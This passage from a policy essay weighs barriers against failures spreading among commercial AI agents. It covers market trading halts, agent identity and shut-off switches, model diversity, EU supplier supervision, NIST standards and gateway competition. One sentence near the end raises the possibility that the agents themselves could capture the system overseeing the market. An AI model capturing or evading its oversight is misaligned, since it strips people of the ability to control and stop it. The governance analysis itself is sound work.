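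Trading pauses have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Dealers then struggled to price funds because they could not get reliable prices for the shares the funds held. Halting one part of a linked system can therefore cause trouble in another.

China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if the stock market fell 5 per cent and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. On 7 January the market reached the first limit within about a quarter of an hour. When trading resumed, investors rushed to sell before the second limit, and the market reached it within about two minutes. Economists call this rush the magnet effect. China suspended the rule the next day. The thresholds were unusually close together, so the episode is stronger evidence against that design than against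 halts in general.

The American stock market halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, and no halt led to a second one on the same day. A group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no significant magnet effect. But its members had helped design and run the system, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without halts. Short halts seem useful when prices fall because buyers have temporarily disappeared, and less useful when there is real bad news.

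Halting agents would be harder than halting share trading, which goes through a limited number of exchanges and trading systems under one regulator. An order over A2A goes straight from the café to the roaster. Marketplaces or payment companies could stop the orders that go through them, but someone would have to decide which purchases were essential. A five-minute pause is harmless for coffee orders but might not be for a hospital's emergency orders.

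### Identity and shut-off

"Distributional AGI Safety" proposes giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a cryptographic identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. This would let a marketplace cut off one faulty agent without stopping the rest. An agent might also have to deposit money before risky work and lose it if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. Ordinary sanctions don't work on software, so the deposit puts pressure on the owner instead. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement designed for human agents may fail when AI agents act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret.

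A shut-off also has to reach work that an agent has passed on. Suppose the café's agent asks a delivery company's agent to book a van, and that agent asks a third to pay the deposit. Stopping the café's agent leaves the other two working. A marketplace could record the whole chain of requests and stop all of them, but the café has no authority over the delivery company's agent outside that marketplace.

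The simplest way to get around an identity rule is for owners to share their passwords with their agents. The NIST engineers say this has become common and that businesses may then struggle to tell an agent from a customer. Banning password sharing would do little unless the secure method was also easy to use.

Identity checks also create new risks to privacy and competition. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what these checks mean for the people behind the agents. Cryptography could partly protect their privacy. For example, a café's agent could prove that it can pay $340 without revealing that its budget is $500. "Virtual Agent Economies" raises the possibility of banning deals with unregistered agents, which would let whoever controlled the register shut a firm out of trade. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a proposed Internet standard,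 would have several registrars compete so that no single organisation controls identity. But registrars that compete for customers may be tempted to check those customers less carefully.

### Variety of models

A rule requiring variety in the models that agents use would limit correlated failures, which gateways and identity checks do not address. For example, a payment network might allow no more than 40 per cent of its agents to depend on one company's models. If that company failed, at least 60 per cent of the agents would keep working, provided that the remaining suppliers could handle any extra load.

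The network would have trouble checking compliance, because A2A does not reveal which model an agent uses. A firm could technically comply by buying two products built on the same model, or by using models from two companies that make many of the same mistakes. The rule would also push some firms towards worse models. It might be better to require hospitals and other essential services to switch off their main model for a day and show that they can cope.

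### Supervising common suppliers

The European Union already supervises suppliers that many financial firms share. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep records of their contracts with technology companies. Supervisors use these records to find suppliers whose failure would affect many firms at once. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

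Supervisors can inspect these suppliers, demand information and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. Suppliers can decline a recommendation if they explain why. As a last resort, national authorities can order financial firms to stop using a supplier's service. Such an order is hard to impose when many firms depend on the supplier, because leaving suddenly could cause the disruption the law aims to prevent.

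Supervision of this kind tries to make a shared failure less likely and to ensure that customers can leave, but it doesn't keep agents separate. It applies only to finance, so thousands of cafés could depend on a model company that it doesn't cover.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* makes a broader case for including suppliers. The café decides what its agent should achieve, but the agent decides how. The model's developer may know its weaknesses but not how the café uses it, and the café doesn't know the weaknesses. Neither knows about some risks that arise only when several companies' products interact. The paper proposes keeping the user mainly responsible but giving suppliers duties that match their knowledge and control. It also argues that supervision after the event is ineffective when agents act without waiting for approval. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal would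 probably give Microsoft more duties, so self-interest does not obviously explain the conclusion.

Reid and colleagues reach a compatible result from the point of view of a firm that deploys agents. As the firm's agents deal with more outsiders, more of the necessary controls depend on shared rules and public infrastructure. They identify who could act on each risk but make no policy recommendations, so they leave open who should pay for the infrastructure and what should happen to a firm that refuses to use it.

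### Standards work at NIST

The American government has so far relied on voluntary standards, many of them from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues) proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The project does not cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions might, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. It therefore leaves out the roaster's main problem, how to deal with an unknown café's agent.

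Later that month NIST launched a wider programme, described in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The programme supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent identity and security. One goal is for agents to "interoperate smoothly", so the programme is at least as much about connecting agents as about keeping them separate.

The NIST centre that launched the programme is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the NSA and CISA. The ten voluntary practices include shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before restarting. They are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. NIST still has to clarify how developers, deployers and users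 should divide responsibility for incidents, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House, and that it had stopped publishing its research. The centre still publishes some documents, and on 24 November it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The present administration seems unlikely to mandate barriers between agents. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

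### Access through controlled links

Competition authorities want large companies to open their platforms, as the European cases over WhatsApp and Android show, while the safety proposals call for companies to restrict access to them. A gateway could protect customers from faulty agents and also shield its owner from competitors.

A law could try to combine open access with partial separation by requiring a marketplace to admit every agent that meets published conditions, but only through a gateway that limits speed and spending. American regulators did something similar when they let customers connect any telephone equipment that met technical standards. Europe's messaging law also combines a right to connect with a duty to preserve security.

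The main difficulty is that the gateway's owner may also run an agent. If a marketplace delays outside agents by a minute for safety checks but its own agent by only a second, its own agent will get every bargain that sells out within that minute. WhatsApp's slow progress with outside messengers suggests that an owner can meet a duty to connect without making the connection very useful.

Equal treatment would help, even if it is slow. A regulator could impose the same one-minute delay on every agent, including the owner's. It would also need to set the conditions itself, require the owner to give reasons for blocking an agent, and provide a quick appeal. Customers would get slower service, but the owner could no longer use safety as an excuse to favour itself.

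With those conditions, controlled access looks like a workable way to protect against cascading failures, but not correlated ones. Regulators would also have to consider how many links to require, because the number that best protects one network can be wrong for a neighbouring one.

### Do barriers favour the largest firms?

Critics of safety rules often argue that only large firms can afford to comply. The strength of the objection depends on the kind of rule. Compare one agent maker that has 10,000 customers with another that has 10 million:

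| Rule | Small maker | Large maker |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificate costing $200,000 a year | $20 per customer | 2 cents per customer |
| Tax of a tenth of a cent per message between companies, with 5,000 messages per customer a year | $5 per customer | $5 per customer, or less if it does more of the work itself |
| Limit of 1,000 orders a minute for each maker | One order per customer every 10 minutes | One order per customer about every 7 days |

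The certificate strongly favours the large maker, while the limit on orders hardly affects the small one. So not every barrier helps the largest firms, though many of the easiest rules to write do. The order limit in the table would be far too strict for a company with 10 million customers, but a looser version could still restrain the largest makers without affecting the rest. The largest makers would have a reason to split into subsidiaries to avoid the limit, so regulators would need to know who owned each one.

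Having no barriers can favour large firms too, because network effects help whichever firm is ahead. A serious failure might also drive customers towards well-known companies, even if small ones had been just as careful.

Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure requirements that take account of a firm's size, and taxes on dangerous concentrations of computing power. Their employer, Google, sells models, cloud services and an agent registry, and could afford almost any certificate, but these measures would also apply to it. They also acknowledge that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture the system that oversees the market. Whoever controlled that system could use the switch that stops faulty agents to shut off a competitor's agents.
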